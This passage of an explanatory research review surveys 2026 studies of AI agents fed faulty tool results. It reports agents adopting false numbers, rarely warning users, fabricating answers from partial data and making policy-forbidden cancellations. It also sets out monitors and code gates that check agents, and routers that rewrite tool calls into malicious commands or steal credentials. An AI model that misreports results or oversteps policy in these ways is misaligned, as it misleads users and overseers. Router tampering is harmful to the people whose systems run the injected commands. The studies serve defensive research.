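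The percentages cover only runs in which the model adopted the false number, about one in five for the larger Qwen model. Out of all 900 runs, the larger model wrote down the correct value and then gave the false one in 111, or 12%. The smaller model did so in 259, or 29%. The 96.0% figure also overstates how often the larger model suspected a wrong number, because the "conflict" label includes remarks about formatting and rounding. The figures for the correct value don't have that problem, although a model could mention the value without believing it.

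With search results, the same two models mentioned a conflict in 59.3% and 49.9% of adopting runs. The two OpenAI models did so in only 4 to 15% of adopting runs across both tools. But OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and the full reasoning may mention conflicts that the summaries omit.

Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, and nearly every model did so in the arithmetic test. This also suggests that agents noticed problems, because an agent with no doubts about a calculation has little reason to run it again.

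Even so, across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content warned the user. Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search cases, accounted for most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 27 of its 43 available reasoning summaries from the search test, but none of those 43 answers warned the user.

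The answer format may be partly responsible. The prompts required agents to end with a line containing a short answer or a number, with no option to report that the value was uncertain. Agents could have added a warning above that line, but they weren't instructed to. In the tests by Dip and colleagues, warned agents gave far fewer wrong answers when they were allowed to reply "cannot be determined".

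### The same number from a tool and from the user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false content in the user's message instead of through a tool. For search results and summaries, this made little difference. For calculations, it made an enormous one:

| False content | Adopted from the tool | Adopted from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Sub-agent's summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% |
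| Calculations | 40.2% | 1.8% |

Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the interaction, so the results may not mean that agents trust calculators and distrust people. With the code executor, the prompt told the agent to "use the tool to solve the problem", so an agent that substituted its own answer would have departed from its instructions. The agent had also written the program and could see that it was correct. A number in a user's message comes without any working, and a user who supplies an answer and still asks for the calculation may want someone to check it.

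The 1.8% shows that the models could do these sums and prefer their own result in some circumstances, but not how much of the change came from the source of the number.

### When it is reasonable to trust a tool

An agent that prefers a tool's answer to its own may be acting sensibly, just as people use calculators because calculators make fewer mistakes, and look facts up because facts change. The override rate only partly addresses this objection, because it is limited to questions that the model gets right, and the agent doesn't know in advance which questions those are.

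Suppose a model is right with probability *a*, a tool is right with probability *t*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favor of the tool are

*t*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *t*))

The agent should therefore side with the tool whenever *t* is greater than *a*. GPT-5.4-nano got 93.6% of the arithmetic problems right by itself. If a code executor returned a wrong number once in a million runs, the odds would favor the executor by about 68,000 to 1. On this reasoning, GPT-5.4-nano's override rate of 60.2% on calculations is too low, because the model should nearly always have trusted the tool.

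Search is less reliable than a calculator, but the same argument applies. On average, the six models used in the tests of remedies answered 52.7% of the search questions correctly without the tool and 94.2% with accurate results. With those figures, the formula gives odds of about 15 to 1 for the search result. An agent should override that result only if it is more than about 94% sure of its own answer, as it perhaps should be about Laika.

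The results for different kinds of question help show whether agents actually reason this way:

| Search questions | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Answer changes slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Answer changes fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

The possibility that facts had changed explains little of why agents gave up correct answers. On questions whose answers never change, agents adopted fewer falsehoods overall, but the override rate was almost the same. If agents had deferred because the facts might have changed, that rate should have been much lower. Agents could still treat their memory as unreliable for other reasons.

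The arithmetic results fit the objection better. Agents adopted 13.0% of the false results in addition and 57.1% in logarithms, so they relied on the tool more when the answer was harder to work out. But some of the false answers were impossible, and trust in calculators can't justify accepting those, just as trust in search engines can't justify naming "11" as chancellor. The logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, for example, can't be negative, because 2.5 raised to a negative power is less than 1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B adopted the false value in all 150 of its logarithm runs, including the half in which the researchers had reversed the sign. Across all models and operations, agents adopted 14.7% of the numbers with a reversed sign.

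The override rate for the sub-agent is weaker evidence than it looks. It was 49.4% for papers published after the models' training data ended, so any correct answer must have been a guess, perhaps from a title such as *Human ticklishness is a widespread, culturally shared and bodily organized sensory experience*. An agent has good reason to prefer a report from a sub-agent that has supposedly read the paper. In another test, with four-choice questions about long documents, the override rate reached 91.9%. The agent hadn't seen those documents either, and random guessing would pass the two-out-of-three test on about 16% of questions. The 18.8% override rate for famous papers is more convincing, because the models had probably learned what those papers claim.

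A test is more natural when the tool makes its own mistakes than when researchers insert them. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked small Qwen2.5 agents to sort research papers into 40 subjects. The agents could consult a neural network that predicts a paper's subject from its text and citation links. The largest agent gave the same answer as the network at least 97.6% of the time. In 83% of cases, it made only one tool call, reading the prediction but not requesting a score designed to flag likely errors.

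This deference looked harmful only against a very demanding standard. Someone who knew in hindsight which available method was right for each paper would have scored 65.6%, while the agent scored 48.1%. Wang and Vemuri then tried to build rules for deciding when to distrust the network, but most of its errors were hard to predict. A simple rule scored 47.5%, and their best estimate of what the available signals allowed was 53.7%. For papers with mostly same-subject neighbors, following the network was much better than ignoring it. The agent was right 71% of the time when it followed the network and 42% of the time with no tool. These results may not apply to larger agents because they come from one family of small models that were instructed to consult the tools.

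Checking also costs money. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has a wrong account number, and the firm would lose the full $1,250 by paying it. A check that always catches the error saves an average of $1.25 per payment. That justifies an automatic lookup that costs a few cents, but probably not five minutes of a bookkeeper's time.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) used this kind of calculation to find the best choices in 324 simulated collaborations with unreliable partners. The models often checked too much. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where none was worthwhile, although it adopted most of the false search results in Yang and colleagues' smaller experiment. Perhaps it checks only when given an explicit option to check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6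 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The task was easier than using a real search engine in one respect, because the prompts described how each partner behaved, whereas an agent has to guess how often a search engine is wrong.

Even if it is reasonable to follow a tool, the agents should have warned users about the discrepancies. If an agent calculates 7.047 and the tool returns 8.456, the agent can easily report both numbers, and the user may be able to tell which is right.

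### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues added one of three short instructions to the prompts of six models. The instructions told the agent to compare the tool's result with what it already knew ("Compare"), to run one substantially different check if the result conflicted with its knowledge ("Verify"), or to report competing claims to the user ("Disclose"). Each cell below gives accuracy when the tool was right, then the adoption rate for plausible falsehoods.

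| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Comparing reduced how often agents adopted false results, most of all for search and sub-agents, but it also made agents reject some correct information. Much of the loss of accuracy in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Qwen3-30B also received the false answer in only about half as many runs as before, so it may have started answering from memory instead of searching.

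Verifying did not reduce accuracy in this way, but the extra tool calls took time and money. For search, it lowered adoption of false results by only 4.0 percentage points on the same questions. Verifying was difficult in this test because every further search led to the same false answer. The code executor would also have altered the numbers from a different program, though an agent could have discovered the fault by printing the number 1. Verification might work better where accurate sources are available. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false calculations fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but its adoption of false search results rose slightly, from 83.4% to 85.0%.

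The instruction to disclose conflicts did little to reduce adoption, and Muse Glimmer adopted 61.5% of the sub-agent's false claims with it, up from 49.9% without it. The instruction's main purpose was to get agents to warn the user, but Yang and colleagues measured its effect on adoption and accuracy, not how often agents gave a warning.

### Reliability labels

A search provider could mark each result with an estimate of its reliability. When Yang and colleagues labeled the false results "low" and told agents to consider the label, the average rate at which agents adopted those results fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the label "high", the rate was 74.9%. With a numerical score of 0.10, it was 71.5%, so agents still adopted most results marked as barely reliable. Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect.

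All the results an agent saw carried the same label, so it couldn't choose a better-rated source. Labels may be more useful when sources disagree. Still, other experiments also suggest that models use reliability information poorly:

- *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with advice from a predictor of stated accuracy. Both moved substantially toward the advised answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than chance. They did so even at 0%, when the advice is a reason to choose something else.
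- *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between a source's reliability and how far GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini changed their beliefs (0.03 and 0.02). Presenting the claim as a search result didn't help.
- In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma followed a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when its source was supposedly 20% reliable and 58.6% when it was supposedly 90% reliable. GPT-5.4 changed little.

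Gemma's response in the last experiment may be quite reasonable, since a source that is right 90% of the time deserves some trust. The paper cautions that its results don't establish whether the models deferred too much. But the results do show that labels can be dangerous. A model that relies on them, as Gemma did, will follow more wrong answers from a bad source if that source is rated high than if it is rated low.

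More precise information doesn't necessarily help. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities that their partners were reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones.

### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues further trained three open models on search tasks in several ways, which produced small gains or made the models worse. Training them to imitate successful runs made all three less accurate when the search results were correct. GPT-OSS-20B lost 11.0 points of accuracy and adopted falsehoods 12.1 points more often. Adding examples of agents resisting false results didn't reliably fix this. The examples came from a Qwen model, which may have made them a poor fit for the other models.

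Training the models on pairs of answers to prefer the one without the falsehood reduced adoption of false results in all three. The largest reduction was only 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. Rewarding correct answers largely preserved accuracy but reduced adoption only in Qwen3-30B. The worst outcome came from training Gemma-4-12B to match another model's outputs, which cut its accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0% and slightly raised adoption. The training sets were small (258 example runs for one method and 327 pairs of answers for another), so larger ones might do better.

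The researchers also examined the numbers that three models compute while processing text. From these numbers, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the agent had accepted a correct calculation or a false one. The models therefore contained information about the fault, but this information didn't change their answers.

*Steering* is an attempt to use such information by adding a pattern to a model's internal numbers as it writes. Here the pattern was the average difference between false and correct tool outputs. On 100 new problems with false outputs, weak steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of them from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. The model still got every problem right when the tool worked. The strongest steering cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with a working tool fell to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, weak steering reduced adoption by only three points,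 and accuracy on the false outputs fell from 17% to 7%. Subtracting the pattern raised that model's accuracy to as much as 36%, so the pattern doesn't simply control how much a model distrusts tool outputs.

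## Tools that fail with and without an error message

Researchers break tools on purpose to compare loud faults, which produce an error message, with quiet ones, which don't. They have done so since at least 2024, when Sun and colleagues gave five language models a broken calculator.

### A calculator that lies

The models had to solve 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). The prompt included the calculator's output, which the researchers had altered by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or reversing the sign.

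| Model | Best accuracy without the calculator | With a correct calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

The weaker models mostly copied the wrong output, sometimes with an invented justification. The table somewhat overstates the damage because its first column gives the best result from three prompts. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 got 46% right with the broken calculator. When the researchers added that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify its output, accuracy rose to 81%.

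The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Half of the outputs were correct, so guessing would have scored 50%. Without any warning, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. The larger models rejected most wrong outputs even on problems they couldn't solve. But they seemed to compare strings more than quantities, because rejection depended heavily on how many characters differed from the correct answer and much less on the numerical size of the error.

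### One fault in a longer task

In the calculator test, a model only has to look at one output. Kraishan measured how often agents notice a fault while reading many results and trying to finish a task. He used 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. In most runs, his software made a single tool call either fail with a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter, or return a plausible wrong value. The other runs had no fault.

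Six models completed 1,920 runs. Kraishan excluded 226 of them because the planned fault never occurred. Another model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. This judge wasn't told which runs contained a fault, and it agreed with Kraishan's labels in 85.9% of 92 cases.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
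| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, in a run with no fault | 26.8% |

Agents reacted to the three kinds of error message at nearly the same rate (91.2 to 91.6%), even though a timeout only requires a retry and a missing tool requires a new plan. They evidently responded more to the presence of an error message than to what had gone wrong.

The 58.8% suggests that agents caught most of the wrong values, but the last row casts doubt on this. Agents also reported a problem after more than a quarter of the calls that had worked, so they would have complained about some of the altered results anyway. Suppose agents complain about 26.8% of results regardless of whether they are correct, and notice a share *s* of the faults in the rest. Then

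0.588 = 0.268 + (1 − 0.268) × *s*

which makes *s* about 44%. The same correction lowers the figure for error messages only slightly, to 88%. These are rough estimates. Kraishan measured the no-fault rate at the middle of a run, whereas the wrong values typically arrived near the beginning, and the 95% interval for the 58.8% runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

Because of the false alarms, someone who investigated every complaint from these agents would often find nothing wrong and might eventually stop investigating.

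The study has other limitations. Its models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, are small or old by current standards. Each run contained at most one fault, so the results don't show how agents cope with a tool that keeps failing. Runs were also capped at 15 tool calls, and 27% reached the cap. An agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it was counted as not having noticed.

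### Longer reasoning and reminders to check

Kraishan paired each of three *reasoning* models, which work through a problem at length before they respond, with an *instruct* model from the same family, which answers without that phase. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat faulty results as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after a fault. They recovered about as often as the instruct models.

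Much of the difference in noticing comes from the Qwen pair, where the rate was 67.5% for the reasoning model and 84.0% for the instruct model. The difference was smaller for Claude and statistically unclear for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs are too few to support a general claim about reasoning models, but they are a reason not to choose one on the assumption that it will be more careful.

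Kraishan also told the Claude pair to briefly check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues' warning had worked much better, perhaps because their models had only one output to examine. Kraishan's agents had to apply a general instruction to every result while keeping track of a task.

Results from one family of models aren't enough to show whether such prompts work, and other experiments have had better results. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the instruction to verify helped somewhat, mainly with calculations. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in tasks where agents could often switch to an alternative tool. With a prompt that mentioned possible failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate after a temporary quiet fault rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, and Gemini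 3.1 Pro's rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve (9.50% without the prompt and 9.25% with it). The faults in these tasks include impossible values, such as a negative number of items in stock, which may be easier to spot than a price that is 20% too high. Even with the prompt, the two models that improved did far worse than the roughly 70 to 75% they achieved on the same kind of task without faults.

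### Noticing and recovering

Agents in Kraishan's data recovered no more often when they treated a faulty result as a problem (55.6% of runs) than when they didn't (55.7%). A run counted as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in the model's own fault-free run.

Comparing recovery rates for noticed and unnoticed faults is misleading because they tend to be different kinds of fault. Agents nearly always noticed that a tool had disappeared, but recovered in only 39.9% of those runs, since noticing doesn't bring the tool back. They often missed a wrong value and finished in the right state anyway. When Kraishan compared runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high if the agent noticed it. This ratio fell to 1.29, and was no longer statistically significant, when he also accounted for which model was running. Noticing may therefore help, but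 some of the apparent benefit comes from better models being better at both noticing and recovering.

Recovery is also a noisy measure. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a modest benefit from noticing the fault would be hard to detect.

A test of newer models shows more clearly where recovery breaks down. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, partly finished tasks from e-commerce workflows in commercial use. The record of the earlier steps contained a correct value, an obvious failure or a plausible wrong value, and was otherwise identical. Each model faced 167 such situations in all three versions:

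| Value in the record | Success rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Correct | 71.6–82.7% |
| Obvious failure | 50.7–56.4% |
| Plausible but wrong | 27.7–40.3% |

The models noticed the wrong value in only 20.8 to 33.6% of runs, well below Kraishan's figure. But Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required an agent to both identify the anomaly and do something about it. Their agents had also inherited the wrong value from a record instead of requesting it themselves.

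In every case, the agent could have gotten the correct value by calling the original tool again. Agents that noticed a problem and made that call succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but didn't make it. Some agents retrieved good evidence but didn't use it properly. One reconstructed the correct times of comments in a video stream, then changed its definition of the period it was supposed to examine and picked the wrong comment.

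Zhang and colleagues also had three models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all.

Agents noticed wrong numbers far more often (34.2%) than categories that were too broad or too narrow (9.9%). Zhang and colleagues give the example of a viewer who mainly watches local football. One video mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and a faulty tool lists the viewer's interest as "blockchain". Blockchain is a normal interest, so an agent can see the mistake only by looking at what this viewer watches.

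### Partial data and confident answers

An agent's report to the user after a fault matters as much as whether it recovers, because a user can deal with an honest report of failure. Kaynar and colleagues tested what agents report after faults, using real files, databases and a local web server, which produced some of the errors naturally. They gave four agents 30 tasks and introduced nine kinds of fault, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. A separate model compared each final answer with the true one and graded it as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

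Between 5.5% of runs (DeepSeek-V4) and 25.9% (Llama-3.1-8B) ended in a fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% and 67.6%) but fabricated in 19.0% of runs, so a high success rate says little about how an agent behaves when it fails. The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
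| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

"Fabrication" is too harsh a word for much of this. The agent that reported $32,000 from half of a sales file invented nothing. The result is the same for the user, but the remedy is different, because telling an agent not to make things up won't help if it doesn't know that rows are missing. Kaynar and colleagues confirmed this with a prompt that told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. The prompt reduced fabrication after a denied permission from about 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

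To check that the returned content was responsible for the fabrication, the researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. They rarely questioned the output. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

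When Kaynar and colleagues made agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed less does not necessarily contradict this, because Kraishan compared separately trained models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning. Some reasoning before each action may help an agent notice incomplete data even if a longer reasoning phase adds nothing.

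### A monitor that verifies the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor built around a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error message has appeared, this model reviews each step and can advise the agent, for instance to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor runs up to four checks:

- Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool return.
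- If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the monitor can object to a missing value, since a correct total may not appear in any return.
- The second model checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

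An objection doesn't block the answer. The agent gets one chance to revise it, so a mistaken objection needn't ruin a correct result.

The researchers chose this design after a simpler one failed. They had first asked the second model whether each answer was fabricated, and of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The second model was no better placed than the agent to know whether an answer was true. Recalculating a sum from the rows gives the monitor a definite value to compare with the answer.

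With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the final check for changed questions, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The two Llama agents gained the most correct answers, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5's correct answers fell by 5.7 points and its fabrications by 6.9 points. Some of the improvement may come simply from a stronger model giving advice. That advice added an average of 6.4 model calls per run for agents that took 11 steps.

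The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs it never intervened, because the step-by-step review starts only after an error and those runs had none. The final checks also passed, since $32,000 was the sum of the rows the agent had received.

### Forbidden actions that succeed

A tool can also work as designed and still let an agent's mistake through. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies simulated airline customer service. The agent receives the airline's policy as a document and has tools to change bookings. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists, but not whether the policy allows the customer to cancel it. If the agent overlooks a rule against cancelling, the tool cancels the booking and returns a normal result.

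With GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. An operator who watched only for errors would therefore miss most of the failures. Some of these silent failures may not have violated policy, because an agent can also corrupt a record by making a permitted change to the wrong booking.

Reddy and colleagues added four short checks in code, which they call gates. Before the agent changes anything, a gate reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate tests whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, another enforces the baggage rules, a third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before editing it.

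The gates raised the success rate over 50 tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something. Agents also became more consistent. The share of tasks they would be expected to complete five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

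Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. It rejected 161 calls, none of which appeared in the correct solutions. The baggage gate rejected 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made. Code applies a badly written rule as reliably as a good one, so the gates need testing too.

The cancellation gate, which checks the booking rather than relying on the customer's account, was most useful when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without it in at most one of 16. A reminder of the policy probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent could know the rule and still believe the customer.

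But blocking an action doesn't complete the task. In another case, the agent failed all five attempts, repeatedly hitting the gate's rejection without finding a permitted alternative. Gates also didn't help in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules. The success rate was lower with gates (57.8%) than without them (62.5%), partly because a bug in one gate rejected corrected calls.

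### What a check in code can and cannot catch

An agent told to be careful must still decide which results to check, and a tool that fails without an error message gives it little sign that anything is wrong. Code can check every call, use records that the agent didn't consult, and block an action until it passes the check. It isn't clear how much each of these contributes. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked in the cases without deception, and the reasons their gates returned may have helped agents find another plan.

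Developers already use code to handle tool failures that produce an error message. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), Google's agent toolkit retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model, and OpenAI's toolkit turns a tool's error into a message that the model can read. Neither mechanism runs when a tool returns a wrong number, because the call hasn't failed.

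Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built checks for quiet faults using software that looks for regularities in normal runs, such as a price that is always positive or a field that always repeats the agent's request. If a tool's output later breaks one of these rules, the software passes it on with a note that describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. Across four models, agents completed 28.1% of tasks with quiet faults, up from 10.9%. In a further experiment with two of the models, a warning without the list of tools did not improve completion, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 percentage points.

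These checks worked well partly because the artificial faults suited them. The same software detected about 46% of a separate set of faults that imitated real incidents. It flagged 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. A rule that prices must be positive, for example, cannot detect a false but well-written summary.

In the earlier invoice example, code could confirm that $1,480 minus $230 is $1,250 and that the account number matches the firm's register of suppliers. But if the register is wrong, the payment still passes. If the database returned only half of the supplier's invoices, the total still matches the invoices the agent received, and code can detect the gap only if it has an independent count of the invoices. Cryptographic signatures on responses have a similar limit, since they can show that nobody altered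 a response on the way but not that it was right. Code also can't easily apply a rule that calls for judgment, such as paying only for work of acceptable quality.

Somebody also has to think of the rule, which may not happen until after the first failure. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that he runs. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the assistant expected news. The model turned the page into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to him, so an explicit error reached him as a plausible report. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the 827 checks had prevented none of them, although checks of this kind could stop 87% from happening again.

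A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. That is some evidence that human suspicion is useful, but Wu included only incidents that the automated indicators had missed for a time, which biases the comparison in favor of people. The failures also went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

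## Responses altered between the model and the agent

In the experiments so far, the false content came from a tool or another source the agent consulted. The model's own response can also change before the agent acts on it. Many agents reach the model through a router instead of connecting directly to the company that runs it, and the router's operator can read and rewrite everything that passes through. A router lets a developer use many models with one account and switch providers when one is down. Some routers are also cheaper than the provider, or work in countries the provider doesn't serve.

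Users can usually add a router by changing one setting. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. A custom address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own address or access key. This count covers applications that allow a router and doesn't measure how many people use one.

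### Two encrypted connections

Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of tampering, because the router is one of the parties the agent encrypts for. As Xie and colleagues explain, the router ends one secure connection and opens another. For the invoice payment, that works as follows:

1. The firm enters the router's web address in the agent's settings, in place of the provider's.
2. The agent encrypts its request and sends it to the router, which decrypts it.
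3. The router picks an account with the provider, opens a second encrypted connection and passes the request on.
4. The model writes a tool call that pays $1,250 to the supplier. The provider encrypts it and sends it to the router, which decrypts it again.
5. The router encrypts the response for the agent, which decrypts it and makes the payment.

Between steps 4 and 5, the router holds the payment instruction as readable text and could replace the account number. The agent can confirm that the response came from the router it was told to use, but it cannot verify what the model wrote. If the altered tool call has the right form, the software executes it. The router could also change a request on its way to the model, for instance by altering the invoice amount.

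A request may pass through several routers in a row. For example, a developer might buy access from a reseller, who buys it from a wholesaler, who uses a third service. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the user typically configures only the first router and can't see the rest.

Non-malicious routers can also change what passes between an agent and a model. OpenRouter's documentation page *Router Metadata* says that the service may shorten the text sent to the model, run its own tools or switch to a fallback. The response doesn't show any of this by default, but users can ask for a record. A difference between what the model wrote and what the agent received is therefore not proof of an attack.

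Someone using a chatbot through the same router would receive the same altered text but could read it before acting on it. If the chatbot recommends a command that downloads a program from an unfamiliar website, the user may notice the address and decide not to run it. An agent's software runs the command without that check. It is unclear how much the chance to read protects people. Many can't tell whether a command is safe, and Shaw and Nave's participants usually adopted a chatbot's wrong answer even to a puzzle they could have solved. No study described here has measured how often people spot a command that a router has changed.

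### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers, bought on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that works through the full paper, the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also let the routers see *canary credentials*, which are working keys to a cloud account that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use indicates theft.

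| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code inserted into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Planted Amazon cloud credential used | 0 | 17 |
| Cryptocurrency taken from a test wallet | 0 | 1 |

The researchers counted a router in the first row only if it had changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software installation. The wallet held less than $50.

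The thefts in the other two rows didn't require changing a response. A router can copy a password or key from a request and return exactly what the model wrote, so neither a person nor an agent checking the response would see anything wrong.

About 2% of the routers tested inserted malicious code, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general. According to the same blog post, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded enterprise and invitation-only services. Of the 28 paid routers, one inserted malicious code. Even if those 28 had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The tests may also have missed some malicious routers, since a router can pass a test and insert malicious code later.

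A router with an honest operator can still be dangerous if someone else breaks into it. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source router that many teams run themselves. Help Net Security reports that the code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. Accounts differ on how the attackers got in.

### Sessions with nobody approving commands

Liu and colleagues also set up badly protected routers as decoys to see whether other people's traffic would end up there. It did, after other operators, or people reusing their access, built the decoys into working services. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The users presumably did not know that their work was passing through a stranger's decoy. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was already running commands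 without asking anyone.

In those 401 sessions, nobody would have had a chance to stop a changed command before it ran. This doesn't show that 91% of people who use coding agents work this way. The sessions came from users of one agent whose traffic reached a poorly secured router, probably because they or their supplier wanted cheap access, and such users may take more risks than most. One person could also account for several sessions, but *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports 398 separate projects or computers, so it's unlikely that a few heavy users produced the whole result.

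The study also can't show that approval would have protected the other 39 sessions. Their users would have seen an approval prompt, but the researchers didn't change any commands to test whether they would refuse them.

### Twenty routers and no confirmed injection

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, got a more reassuring result from 20 routers, which they call relays. Each offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten advertised lower prices than the official services, and the other ten charged the same or more. In two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart, the researchers asked for ordinary code and setup instructions. Software screened 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses. It flagged 91 responses, all of which the researchers judged harmless.

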